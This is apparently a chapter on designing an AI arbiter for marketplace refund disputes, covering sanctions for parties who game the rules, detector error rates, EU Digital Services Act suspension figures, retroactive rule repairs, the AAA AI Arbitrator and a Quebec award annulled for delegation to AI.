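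The arbiter can ask for missing facts and explain what its rules require, as long as it does the same for both sides. If a buyer writes only that her kettle "doesn't work", the arbiter can ask when it arrived, what happens when she switches it on, and whether she can show this in a video. It can also tell her that the rules cover faults that appear within thirty days. It should ask similar questions of a seller who writes only that the kettle "was fine", and both sides should see all the questions and answers. Buyers may benefit more than experienced sellers, even though the arbiter treats them alike.

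The arbiter shouldn't invent a better story, suggest facts that the buyer hasn't mentioned or choose her strategy. It can even leave the choice of remedy to her if the form explains the difference between a repair, a replacement and a refund. If the marketplace wants to help with drafting, it should provide a separate assistant to both parties and keep those conversations from the arbiter. Otherwise, if a buyer tells the assistant that she isn't sure when the crack appeared, the arbiter may use that against her.

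Suttle and Lillis's results suggest that even a plain list of relevant points would help a little. They had two copies of the same AI advocate argue against each other and gave one copy the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge, though only one difference was statistically significant. The weaker advocate, GPT-4o, seemed to gain more than GPT-5.1.

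The operator can check whether its help is enough on a sample of closed disputes in which only one side had expert help. A skilled writer redrafts the other side's argument without adding facts, and the arbiter decides each dispute with both the original and the new draft. If the new drafts change far more results than a second reading of the original files does, the arbiter is still rewarding advocacy.

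## What to do about a party that games the rules

A single hearing and limits on filings make gaming less rewarding, but some parties will still try it. Suppose a seller splits the order for a $360 coffee machine in two to avoid the signature rule. The arbiter treats the two orders as one, asks for the signature and explains why. A month later he does the same with another machine. The arbiter could ask for the signature again, or it could fine him, stop processing his complaints or close his account.

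### Six responses and the proof they need

| Response, mildest first | Example on the marketplace | Proof the arbiter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the gain | Treat split orders as one and require the signature | The move probably defeats the rule's purpose, whatever the party intended |
| Discount the evidence or vote | Decide a claim without a photograph that also appears in another claim | A specific reason to doubt that item, which the party has had a chance to answer |
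| Warn | Tell the seller what he did and what a repeat will cost him | One documented incident |
| Charge a deposit or costs | Hold $20 with each new claim | A repeat after the warning, in a claim with no reasonable basis |
| Suspend the right to complain | Stop processing the party's complaints for three months | Frequent baseless complaints after a warning, confirmed by a person |
| Exclude | Close the account | Clear proof of deliberate, serious abuse, such as forged documents in several cases |

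The proof has to get stronger because an innocent party loses more from each mistake. If wrongly applying a response does k times as much harm as wrongly withholding it, the arbiter should apply it only when the probability of gaming is above

k / (k + 1)

Wrongly taking $40 from one side does about as much harm as wrongly leaving it with the other, so the arbiter needs to be more than 50% sure before taking it. Closing an honest seller's account may take away his living. If that is 19 times as bad as letting a cheat carry on, the arbiter needs to be 95% sure that the seller cheated before closing the account.

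Deposits and costs can also stop honest people from complaining. Suppose a buyer with a $40 claim has a 30% chance of winning her appeal and must pay $20 if she loses. The appeal is worth 0.3 × $40 − 0.7 × $20, or −$2, on average, so she drops it, although three in ten buyers like her would have won. The marketplace should therefore return the deposit to anyone who had a reasonable argument, even if they lose.

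If the arbiter stops processing a party's complaints, that party must still be able to answer complaints from others. Otherwise, any buyer who deals with a seller in this position could claim a refund unopposed.

### Deciding the claim before the misconduct

Suppose a buyer's kettle arrives broken, but her photograph of it is blurred, so she sends a sharper one she found online. If the arbiter recognises the online photograph, should she lose her refund?

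The arbiter should first decide the refund without the false photograph, then decide what to do about the photograph. If it dismissed the claim to punish the buyer, the seller would keep the money for a broken kettle. The punishment would also depend on the price of the goods, since the same lie would cost one buyer $15 and another $2,000. And sellers would learn to search buyers' files for misconduct instead of answering their complaints. The operator can separate the two decisions by using a different model run for each and leaving the accusation out of the run that decides the refund.

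Under the doctrine of unclean hands, a judge can refuse certain remedies, such as an injunction, to a party who has behaved badly in the same matter. In *Keystone Driller v. General Excavator* (1933), the US Supreme Court threw out a patent owner's infringement claims because the owner had paid a man to keep quiet about an earlier use of the invention. The doctrine stops a party from using a court to complete a fraud and deters misconduct without a separate proceeding.

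But the doctrine applies only when the misconduct bears directly on what the party is asking for. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), an employer accused of age discrimination discovered that the worker it had dismissed had copied confidential documents. The Supreme Court let her claim continue but held that her misconduct could reduce the remedy, generally by ruling out reinstatement and ending her back pay on the date the employer learned of the copying. An arbiter can reach a similar result by deciding the merits first and the penalty second. In the *Keystone* situation, the arbiter rarely needs the doctrine, because a claim fails for lack of proof if the party has corrupted the evidence it depends on.

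An arbiter that separates the two decisions can still treat misconduct as evidence about the facts. If a seller deletes his packing video after the buyer complains, he probably expected it to hurt him. Lawyers call this reasoning an adverse inference. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith wouldn't produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. US federal courts are now more careful about lost electronic records, and their rules of procedure let a judge presume that a lost file was unfavourable only if the party that lost it meant to deprive its opponent of it.

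An arbiter can go further and rule against whoever withholds evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews social media platforms' decisions for users in the EU, may decide for the user by default if a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that 72% of the centre's 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026 were defaults.

Many of those users might have lost even with a full review. Platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, and the centre sided with the user in only 35% of those it could review. The platforms may have sent their strongest cases, so users could have won more often in the rest. The platforms may also have had a valid reason to withhold content. *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* quotes a YouTube spokesperson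 as saying that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data.

A default ruling can still be a fair way to decide who bears the loss when evidence is missing, but it isn't a finding that the absent party was wrong. The marketplace should ask for the specific item, state the deadline and the consequence, and accept a good reason for not having it. If the seller still sends nothing, the arbiter can draw an inference about the fact the item would have shown. A missing packing video may suggest that the kettle was already cracked, but it isn't evidence of whether the buyer complained in time.

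### Why a flag is not proof

Suppose 2% of the marketplace's 100,000 monthly disputes involve gaming, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags a party in 5% of honest disputes.

| | Disputes | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Honest | 98,000 | 4,900 |
| Total | 100,000 | 6,700 |

Only 27% of the flags are correct, because honest disputes outnumber gamed ones 49 to 1. If the arbiter fined everyone it flagged $160, honest parties would pay $784,000 a month and cheats $288,000. A single flag therefore justifies a closer look, but none of the listed responses.

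Suppose a second detector with the same error rates checks the flagged disputes. If its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, it flags 1,620 of the 1,800 gamed disputes and 245 of the 4,900 honest ones. About 87% of the disputes with two flags are then gamed. That is enough to justify discounting a photograph or sending a warning, but not closing accounts, because about 245 honest parties would lose theirs every month.

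In practice, detectors rarely make independent mistakes. They often use the same photograph, are trained on the same past cases or are triggered by the same harmless oddity. A buyer in a building where thieves take parcels will report missing deliveries unusually often, which may trigger both a model based on account histories and one based on addresses. If the second detector flags half of the honest disputes that the first one flagged, the share of double flags that are correct falls from 87% to 40%. A human reviewer who knows that a detector has flagged the case isn't independent either.

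The operator can check whether the two detectors make independent errors by running both on a sample of closed disputes that people have established as honest. Of the disputes the first detector flags, the operator measures the share that the second also flags. A share near 5% suggests independence, and a share near 50% means that the second flag adds little. A better second check uses a different source, such as the parcel's weight in the courier's records.

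### How large a penalty has to be

If a party who games the rules gains g, gets caught with probability p, and then loses the gain and pays a penalty F, gaming loses money on average when

(1 − p)g − pF < 0, or F > g(1 − p)/p

If a party gains $40 by gaming a rule and has a 20% chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $160 to make gaming unprofitable on average. This assumes that the arbiter also takes back the $40. If the party keeps it, the penalty must exceed $200.

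The 20% is consistent with the detector's 90%. The detector flags most gamed disputes, but the arbiter should penalise only those it can prove, which may be far fewer.

Wrongly penalising honest parties weakens deterrence, because honesty no longer guarantees that they avoid the penalty. If an honest party also faces the penalty with probability q, the condition for deterrence becomes F > g(1 − p)/(p − q).

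| Cheats the arbiter penalises | Penalty must exceed, no honest party penalised | Penalty must exceed, 5% of honest parties penalised |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $360 | $720 |
| 20% | $160 | $213 |
| 40% | $60 | $69 |
| 80% | $10 | $11 |

Better proof therefore does more good than harsher penalties. If the arbiter can penalise 40% of cheats instead of 20%, the necessary penalty falls by more than half, and a smaller penalty does less harm to anyone wrongly penalised.

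The condition also assumes that the arbiter can collect the penalty. If a buyer can replace a closed account for $3, closing the account costs them only $3. The marketplace then has to rely on preventing the gain, for example by holding refunds to new accounts until a courier confirms the return. A penalty also can't deter people who don't know about it, so the warning needs to state the amount.

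### Article 23 of the Digital Services Act

EU law requires online platforms to act against people who abuse their procedures. Article 23 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers two kinds of abuse:

- If a user frequently posts manifestly illegal content, the platform must suspend its service to that user.
- If a person or organisation frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices or complaints, the platform must stop processing them.

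A notice reports content as illegal, while a complaint appeals against the platform's own decision. "Manifestly" means that a layperson could see the problem without real analysis, so losing an appeal is not enough to meet that standard. The platform must warn the person before suspending them, and the suspension must last for a reasonable period. In each case the platform must weigh at least the number of abusive submissions, their share of all the person's submissions, how serious the abuse and its consequences were, and the person's intention if it can be identified. It must also publish its policy, with examples and the length of suspensions.

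Google usually sends a written warning to people who repeatedly file unfounded legal notices. If they continue, it closes their requests without assessment for up to six months, according to its *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). They can appeal by post.

Maynard (2026), in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and counted 1,654,304 suspensions for unfounded complaints and 438 for unfounded notices. YouTube accounted for 1,516,915 of the suspensions for complaints. Over the same months, platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes they disclosed. These totals don't by themselves show that YouTube silenced a million and a half people for using an appeal system in which users often win.

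YouTube's own reporting doesn't support that conclusion. In its report for the first half of 2025, Google wrote that YouTube doesn't restrict users' ability to complain at all. It counted 114,362 suspended or unprocessed appeals about advertisements on YouTube, and one advertiser can file many appeals. Google's *EU DSA Report* for the previous half-year gave 106,914, counted the same way.

YouTube's 1.52 million "suspensions" are almost certainly advertisement appeals, as the number of complaints in the second half of 2025 also indicates. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a Danish government study by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, put YouTube's complaints at 66,675 a month, or about 400,000 over the six months, so YouTube can't have suspended 1.5 million of the people who filed them. Maynard's total for YouTube is 7.0 million complaints, so about 6.6 million of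 them presumably concerned advertisements. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) points out that YouTube files its advertising data separately, which makes the totals easy to mix up.

That still leaves a thirteenfold rise in half a year, while complaints about advertisements on YouTube roughly quadrupled. Part of the rise may come from a change in counting, since a common EU template for these reports took effect on July 1, 2025. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists another round of reports from August 2026, which could show whether the rise lasted.

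### What the figures show about honest appeals

Maynard calculated the 39% reversal rate from complaints that platforms had decided, so it doesn't show how many of the suspended appeals were justified, which Google closes without assessing. In the first half of 2025, Google reversed 36% of the decided complaints about advertisements on YouTube. At that rate, about 41,000 of the 114,362 suspended appeals would have succeeded. The true number is probably lower, since Google had singled these appeals out as abusive, but nobody can tell how much lower without reading them.

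Google Shopping gives more reason for concern. In the first half of 2025, it suspended 40,355 people and businesses for unfounded complaints, yet it reversed its original decision in 73% of the complaints it decided. Some merchants may repeatedly send hopeless complaints while most send good ones, but an operator should be slow to assume that a complaint is unfounded when nearly three in four succeed.

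An operator can check whether suspensions block too many good complaints by assessing a random sample of the complaints it would otherwise close unread. The suspensions may be justified if 20 in 1,000 of those complaints are good, but if 200 are, the operator is punishing honest appeals.

The arbiter should do the same with its detectors instead of relying on their reported accuracy. TikTok reported a precision of 97.6% for its automated moderation, meaning that 97.6% of the items it acted on deserved it. Trujillo and colleagues counted about 259 million actions that TikTok reported taking on its own initiative under its own rules in the second half of 2025. At that precision, about 6 million of them would be mistakes. But TikTok reversed some 7 million decisions after complaints, and not everybody with a good case complains. The comparison is rough, because some of those complaints concerned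 other kinds of decision and TikTok may have reversed some correct ones, but it suggests that the reported precision is too high.

The 438 suspensions for unfounded notices don't prove that platforms tolerate false reports, either. The count includes only suspensions for reporting content as illegal, whereas platforms mostly enforce their own terms. Google made 67 of these suspensions in the first half of 2025, when it received about 1.7 million legal notices. So few suspensions could mean that abusive reporters are rare, that Google seldom looks for them, or that they stop after a warning.

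### False copyright claims

US copyright law leaves it mostly to the victim to punish a false takedown notice. A copyright owner can have a video removed by sending the platform a notice. Under section 512(f), anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in that notice must pay for the damage, but the victim has to sue and prove that the sender knew the claim was false. In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015), an appeals court held that copyright owners must consider whether a use is legally permitted before they send a notice, but that an honest belief that it isn't permitted is enough, even if unreasonable, so a careless sender faces little risk of liability.

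Lawsuits are a weak deterrent to false notices. If one false notice in a thousand led to a judgment, the penalty would have to be almost $40,000 to deter someone who stood to gain $40 from a notice. In 2019 YouTube sued a man who had used false notices to extort video makers, and he settled for $25,000.

YouTube offers a public web form for removal requests. Google's *Transparency Report* counts a request as attempted abuse if reviewers consider it a likely false claim of ownership. In 2025, more than 6% of requests on the form were attempted abuse, over ten times the rate across YouTube's other removal tools. This counts only the attempts that reviewers noticed, so the true rate may be higher. The *Transparency Report Update* (2026) from Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, also describes continuing exploitation of the takedown system and says that bad actors increasingly use AI.

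A likely reason for the difference between YouTube's tools is who can use them. The weak penalty can't explain it, because section 512(f) applies to removal notices whichever tool the sender uses. Anyone can use the form, but YouTube reserves its most powerful tools for people it has checked. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* explains that Content ID, which automatically finds copies of users' work, is open to only a few thousand vetted users, partly because one bad reference file can produce thousands of false claims.

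The marketplace could similarly pay refunds immediately to buyers with a good record and check everyone else's claims first. This prevents more abuse than an unenforced penalty. It also makes newcomers wait, so the marketplace should keep the wait short and let them earn faster refunds.

### Vexatious litigants

Courts can restrict people who sue too often without barring them from suing. In California, a person who loses at least five cases in seven years without a lawyer, not counting small claims, can be declared a "vexatious litigant." A judge can then require the person to get permission before filing another case. To decide, a judge checks whether the new claim has any merit before the opponent has to answer it.

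In *De Long v. Hennessey* (1990), a US appeals court set conditions for federal court orders that require a person to get permission before filing lawsuits. The judge must give the person notice and a chance to object, list the filings that justify the order, find that they were frivolous or harassing, and restrict no more than the abuse requires. For example, someone who keeps suing one neighbour may need permission to sue that neighbour again, but not to sue an employer.

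An AI arbiter can do the same. When a suspended buyer files a new complaint, the arbiter can check whether it concerns a new order and includes any evidence. If it does, the arbiter hears it. This takes little more work than an automatic reply and protects a buyer who has filed ten bad complaints and then receives a dangerous heater.

California's test counts only losses by people without lawyers. The marketplace shouldn't copy that limit, because a company that files weak cases through its lawyers doesn't meet the test.

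### The same limits for both sides

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished repeat players, such as insurers and landlords, from "one-shotters", who go to court once or twice in their lives. Repeat players know the procedure, employ specialists and can accept losing one case if it helps them in later ones. They can also learn at what point an arbiter imposes sanctions, while a newcomer may pass that point without knowing it exists.

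A limit based only on the number of flags would be unfair to parties with many disputes. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of honest disputes, an honest seller with 300 disputes a month gets about 15 flags. Under a limit of three flags a month, he would lose the right to complain in about a week. A limit based only on the share of disputes flagged would be unfair to newcomers, since a buyer with one dispute and one false flag has a rate of 100%. The marketplace should therefore require both a minimum number and a minimum share, as Article 23 suggests, and count only claims that a person has confirmed as baseless.

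A seller can exploit even a sensible limit if he knows what it is. Suppose the marketplace investigates any large seller when the detector flags more than 10% of his disputes. A seller with 300 disputes a month can game a dozen of them and expect about 25 flags, which keeps him within the limit of 30 in roughly nine months out of ten. At $100 each, the dozen gamed disputes are worth $1,200 a month.

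But repeat players also leave more evidence. Over three months, this seller would collect about 76 flags and an honest seller about 45, a gap that chance would almost never produce. The arbiter should look at long periods when it has the data, and a person should check for an innocent explanation, such as fragile goods. The arbiter should also remove the gain in every case it can prove, so that staying under the limit doesn't entitle anyone to keep the money.

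Buyers and sellers should face the same thresholds for the same misconduct. A buyer who sends a photograph doctored to show a cracked kettle has done the same thing as a seller who sends one doctored to show it intact. The operator can test whether the arbiter treats them alike by using pairs of case files that differ only in which side sent the fake. The same formula can set the penalty for both, based on the gain from cheating and the chance of getting caught. A fixed fee affects parties unequally, because a $20 deposit may stop a poor buyer while a large seller hardly notices it.

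The arbiter should tell any party it sanctions which incident led to the sanction, which rule the party broke, what evidence the arbiter relied on and how long the sanction lasts. In a complaint about YouTube, the German civil rights group GFF argues that users often don't learn why the platform made a moderation decision. A party that has never received a reason may send the same vague appeal five times, and a detector may count the appeals as abuse. Before treating repetition as misconduct, the arbiter should check whether it gave the party something specific to answer.

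A party should be able to appeal a sanction as easily as it can file an ordinary complaint, and a different reviewer should hear the appeal. Exclusion should normally wait until the appeal is over. If a seller is still taking money for goods he doesn't send, the marketplace can block new sales and hold his payments during the appeal, then release the payments if he wins.

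## Repairing the rules and sending cases to people

Sanctioning one seller doesn't close the loophole he used. Other sellers can find the same loophole, and anyone who hears about his case will know where to look. The operator still has to repair the rule after the arbiter has dealt with the seller.

### One repair on the marketplace

Suppose the marketplace closes a case after five days without new evidence, so that each side has time to answer the other. Some sellers start sending their evidence one piece at a time. They submit a packing photograph on the fourth day, the courier's receipt four days later, and a picture of the warehouse shelf four days after that. All the evidence is genuine, but their cases stay open for weeks while they keep the money, and some buyers give up.

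1. Record the loophole. A reviewer who notices a file with nine rounds of evidence writes down the wording that allowed it, what the rule is for, what the seller gained and the case number.
2. Estimate its use. A search finds 3,000 files from the past month in which a seller restarted the clock at least three times. Staff read a random 200 and find no reason except delay in 120 of them, which suggests about 1,800 gamed disputes a month, give or take 200. In those disputes 25% of buyers gave up, compared with 5% elsewhere. That is about 360 extra abandoned claims, worth $36,000 at $100 each, though some of them may have been weak.
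3. Decide the open cases. The operator gives both sides in every open file seven days to send whatever they still have.
4. Change the rule. Each side may now restart the clock once, and a later document counts only if the party couldn't have sent it sooner. Before adopting this wording, the operator applies it to last month's closed files to see which honest parties it would have hurt. It also has a language model search for ways around it.
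5. Tell the parties. A notice gives the new wording, the starting date and an example of an acceptable late document.
6. Measure again. A month later, sellers are delaying only 200 disputes this way.

Some sellers may now be stalling by requesting human review, which would make the repair less effective than the apparent 89%. Over the same month, sellers' requests for a human reviewer rise from 1,000 to 2,200. A review takes about three weeks, and the seller keeps the money during that time too. If sellers made all the extra requests to cause delay, they are now stalling 1,400 disputes, only 22% fewer than before.

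Closing one loophole does little if the seller can use another with only slightly more effort. Delay raises the chance that a buyer gives up by 20 percentage points, so in a $100 dispute it is worth about $20 to the seller. If restarting the clock takes him $1 of effort and asking for a reviewer takes $2, blocking restarts cuts his profit only from $19 to $18. The operator should therefore measure harm, such as how long sellers hold disputed money and how many buyers give up, as well as how often sellers use each loophole. It should also look for a repair that makes delay worth less to the seller, whichever rule he uses to cause it.

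Real repairs have had similar trouble. The badminton federation's second draw still sometimes gave pairs a reason to lose, and Laprevotte's proposal for Community Notes made it harder to hide good notes but easier to promote weak ones.

### What to do with cases already open

The clock was an easy case because a final seven days took nothing away from anybody, but split orders are harder. Suppose the marketplace had no anti-abuse clause when sellers began splitting orders to avoid the signature rule, and it adds one in June. A buyer's $360 coffee machine went missing in May. If the clause applies to her dispute, she gets her money back. But the seller followed the rules published at the time, and he can't collect a signature now.

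The legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out eight requirements of legality in *The Morality of Law* (1964). Rules must be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent with one another, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials must apply them as announced. A backdated clause is not prospective, and it means the arbiter decides the May dispute by a different rule from the one it announced in May.

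If the old wording governs her case, though, the buyer bears the loss from the operator's mistake. And if parties can keep whatever they gain from a loophole before it is closed, they have a reason to find loopholes early and use them heavily. But a backdated clause also affects sellers who split orders for honest reasons and didn't know they would need to prove it. Once an operator can change its rules retroactively, parties who never gamed anything can no longer rely on the published rules.

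Fuller accepted that backdating a rule is sometimes necessary. He imagined a law that voids marriages unless the certificate bears a special stamp, and then the press that prints the stamps breaks down. A retroactive law validating those marriages would rescue the couples from an official failure. In a dispute between two parties, rescuing one usually means taking from the other. The marketplace can avoid this by paying the buyer itself and letting the seller keep the money. If 300 such disputes are open at an average of $250, whoever drafted the rule bears a one-time cost of $75,000. The offer should cover only disputes opened before the notice, or buyers and sellers could stage losses together.

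If the operator won't pay, it can compromise in several ways. It can announce an anti-abuse clause before anyone finds a particular loophole, so that nobody is surprised when the clause is applied to a new trick. The UK government tried something similar in December 2004, when it warned that it would close new schemes for avoiding tax on employees' pay, backdating the change to that day where necessary. Such a warning is less clear than a specific rule, since nobody can list in advance everything it covers. That is tolerable if the arbiter uses the clause only to take back the gain, which the court in *Halifax* didn't regard as a penalty.

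The operator can also impose an interim measure, such as holding the disputed money for 30 days in any case where the clock has restarted three times. The measure should expire unless the operator adopts a permanent rule. Alternatively, the operator can change the rule for future cases only. This is fairest to people who relied on the old wording, but if the notice names a date weeks away, it gives everyone else a last chance to exploit the old rule. If people don't need time to prepare, the new rule can start on the day of the notice.

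Changes in procedure raise fewer objections. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the US Supreme Court asked whether a new law attaches new consequences to events already completed, and said that courts can often apply new procedural rules to pending cases. The marketplace could likewise apply new deadlines to the remaining steps of open disputes, but new penalties only to conduct after the notice.

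### Who should be able to change the rules

An AI arbiter that amends its own rules could close the clock loophole on the day it appears. But a party could then get a rule changed by staging evidence for the change. A seller who wants to stop a rival from shipping in soft envelopes could have friends buy from the rival and file disputes that all blame the envelopes. The arbiter would see a trend and ban the envelopes. Parties would also argue for amendments inside their own disputes, and *Jagged Judges* showed how often a persistent AI persuader can talk models out of borderline verdicts. Even without manipulation, the arbiter would be choosing a rule knowing which party would win under it.

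If the arbiter only flags odd cases and people do everything else, nobody can use the model to steer an amendment to the rules. But repairs are slower, and a party can avoid flags by keeping each case just ordinary enough. A party can also trigger so many harmless flags that staff stop reading them carefully.

An arbiter that drafts amendments for a human committee to accept or reject lies between these two designs. Parties can exploit it by lobbying the committee or by asking for one more consultation. Large sellers would attend every meeting, while a buyer with one dispute would attend none. Delay alone can help parties who are exploiting a rule, as suggested by the nine years between the first warnings about balloon pumps and the rule against their misuse. The committee might also approve whatever the arbiter drafts.

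This third design is still the best, provided the operator limits those weaknesses. Buyers and sellers should both have seats on the body, which should answer each proposal by a deadline and publish its reasons. The arbiter should submit a random sample of the underlying cases with each draft, so that somebody can check whether the complaints about soft envelopes came from related accounts. The arbiter could impose interim measures from a short published list, and each measure would lapse after 30 days.

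The American Arbitration Association also keeps people in charge of changes to its AI Arbitrator. An AI Governance Committee oversees the system, and the Association says feedback from arbitrators in the pilot helped refine how the system identifies claims and evaluates evidence. The Association announces changes in monthly updates. In January 2026, it began letting respondents who had filed a counterclaim send a reply in support of it.

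### A working design for human review

The American Arbitration Association announced its AI arbitrator in September 2025. According to *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), the Association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. The tool launched on November 3 (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). At first it took only two-party construction disputes that could be decided from documents, without a hearing. Both parties must agree to use it, and otherwise the case goes to ordinary arbitration.

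Each party submits its position, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries. The AI then prepares a timeline and an account of the main issues for the parties to comment on. A human arbitrator reviews the AI's analysis of each issue. The AI then drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues. The parties don't see the analysis or the draft. This protects the arbitrator's freedom to disagree with the AI, but it also prevents a party from telling whether the arbitrator changed anything. Travers Smith, a law firm, notes that parties would be interested to know whether the human review confirmed or overturned the AI's decision.

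Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the system had not yet issued an award, partly because both sides have to consent. The Association has since opened it to documents-only commercial disputes as well.

The published results are limited. The American Arbitration Association reports "early results" of 20–25% faster resolution and cost savings of at least 35%. But it had printed the same figures on an information sheet in October 2025 (American Arbitration Association, 2025), before the tool launched, so they can't have started as measurements of live cases. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports the Association's claim that the tool can cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, a reduction of about 44% at the midpoints. The Association's page on the tool doesn't give the number of awards or how often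 arbitrators changed the draft. The rate of changes would be more useful to anyone who wants to copy the design.

The need for consent also limits what the marketplace can learn from the AI Arbitrator. A party that gains from delay can refuse the faster procedure, so the AI Arbitrator will mostly get cases in which both sides want an answer, while the marketplace has to decide disputes in which one side doesn't.

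### An award set aside in Quebec

A human signature doesn't prove that a human made the decision. The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) concerned a care home that signed agreements with a Montreal public health body in August 2019 but received no residents or payment until July 2022. The home claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars. The agreement gave it 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. The health body gave its final refusal in November 2021, but the home's association didn't send the notice until August 2024, and an arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

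The judge, Martin Sheehan, could not reconsider whether that was right, because Quebec law doesn't let a court set aside an award for a legal error. He also rejected the argument that the short deadline was contrary to public policy. He set the award aside on April 22, 2026 because the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure. The arbitrator had based his own reasoning on an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award, none of which existed. The judge concluded, on the balance of probabilities and without expert evidence, that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up checking the result.

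The judge gave several grounds for treating this as a serious breach. The parties had picked this arbitrator from a list of ten and could expect him to decide. He also had a duty to keep his deliberations confidential. Finally, writing reasons tests the decision, since people often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. The ruling does not rule out AI as a drafting tool. An award with a few false references, or one in which AI played a minor part, might survive if the breach had little effect on the integrity of the process or the outcome.

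Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment of its kind. Courts elsewhere may not follow. Bloomberg Government reports that a federal court in California dismissed a similar challenge in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the arbitrator had handed his job to ChatGPT. David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, doubted that an invented citation alone would overturn an award under US federal law. India's Supreme Court has moved closer to the Quebec position with draft regulations of June 2026, which would keep AI "strictly subservient to human judgment" in the courts, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom*.

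The Quebec ruling is less relevant when the parties know the arbiter is an AI system, and more relevant when an operator promises human review, because the judge was concerned that the parties in that case hadn't received the procedure they agreed to. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect overreliance when there are no invented citations. Better models will leave fewer such signs, and a reviewer who approves every draft will let through any trick that fooled the model.

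An operator can measure this by having reviewers write down the outcome they favour, and their main reason, before they see the AI's draft. If their first view differs from the draft in 15% of cases but their final decision differs in only 2%, the draft is probably swaying them, although some of those changes may be correct. The operator can also plant errors in some drafts and count how many the reviewers catch, as long as it corrects the drafts before sending them out. An arbitrator who edits reasons written by an AI loses part of the test that the judge valued, and writing down a first view restores some of it.

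The ruling also gives losing parties a new way to challenge an award. They can't appeal its merits, but they can search it for signs of AI and allege that no human decided the case. The care home's complaint was well founded, but others won't be, and an operator that keeps the reviewer's notes can answer those quickly.

### What outside reviewers find

Outside reviewers often disagree with platforms' decisions. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed the content in 2,907 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 (59%). These figures exclude default rulings. It overturned 52% of decisions to remove content and 63% of decisions to leave it up.

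These figures cover only disputes that users chose to bring, so they aren't error rates for moderation as a whole. Organisations that campaign against hate speech sent many of the disputes. Almost half of those reviewed, 1,433, concerned posts that a platform had left up after someone reported them as hate speech. The centre overturned the platform's decision in 70% of these disputes and in 48% of the rest.

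The differences between categories are more useful to an operator than the total.

| Platform's decision | Disputes reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Left up, reported as fraud or scam | 45 | 80% |
| Left up, reported as hate speech | 1,433 | 70% |
| Removed as restricted goods or services | 100 | 65% |
| Removed as adult nudity or sexual activity | 229 | 48% |
| Left up, reported as misinformation | 310 | 31% |
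| Left up, reported as restricted goods or services | 19 | 0% |

Platforms seem to have been too strict about restricted goods, at least in the disputes users brought, since reviewers reversed most removals but no decisions to leave posts up. A marketplace that found this pattern in its appeals should suspect the rule, or its arbiter's interpretation of it, and start repairing the fault as well as correcting the individual decisions.

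Outside review has its own limits. The centre took 65 days on average to decide, and its decisions don't bind the platforms. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. An outside reviewer of refund disputes would need to be much faster and have the power to move the money.

### Which cases a person should decide

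Suppose the marketplace has about seven people reviewing disputes. At half an hour per dispute, they can review 2,000 a month, or 2% of the caseload, so it matters a great deal which cases they choose.

A person should decide cases that involve new tactics, because the arbiter has no settled example to follow and its answer may decide hundreds of later disputes. The arbiter can refer a case when it suspects that a tactic defeats a rule's purpose but finds no similar past case. The reviewer's decision then becomes the first entry in the record used for the next repair to the rules.

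High-stakes cases justify human review even when the facts look ordinary. On the marketplace, these would include orders above $1,000, dangerous goods and any decision to close an account. Suspected false positives also need review. Good signs of a false positive are a flag on an account with a long clean record, two sources of evidence that contradict each other, or a specific innocent explanation that the arbiter can't check.

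The operator should reserve perhaps 400 of the 2,000 reviews for disputes drawn at random. If neither the arbiter nor the losing party notices that a loophole was used, nobody will refer the case, but a random sample gives staff some chance of finding the loophole.

Parties can exploit every rule that sends a case to a person. A buyer can claim $1,100 for a $90 kettle to pass the $1,000 threshold, so the arbiter should use the price of the order. A seller can call a routine argument unprecedented. A party can also ask for a person simply because people are slow, as in the repair of the evidence clock. The extra 1,200 requests a month would bring the total to 3,200, but staff can handle only 2,000. After three months the backlog would be 3,600 cases, and a new case would wait almost eight weeks. The sellers who caused the backlog would benefit from the delay, and an honest seller whose account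 the arbiter had wrongly frozen would have to wait in the same queue.

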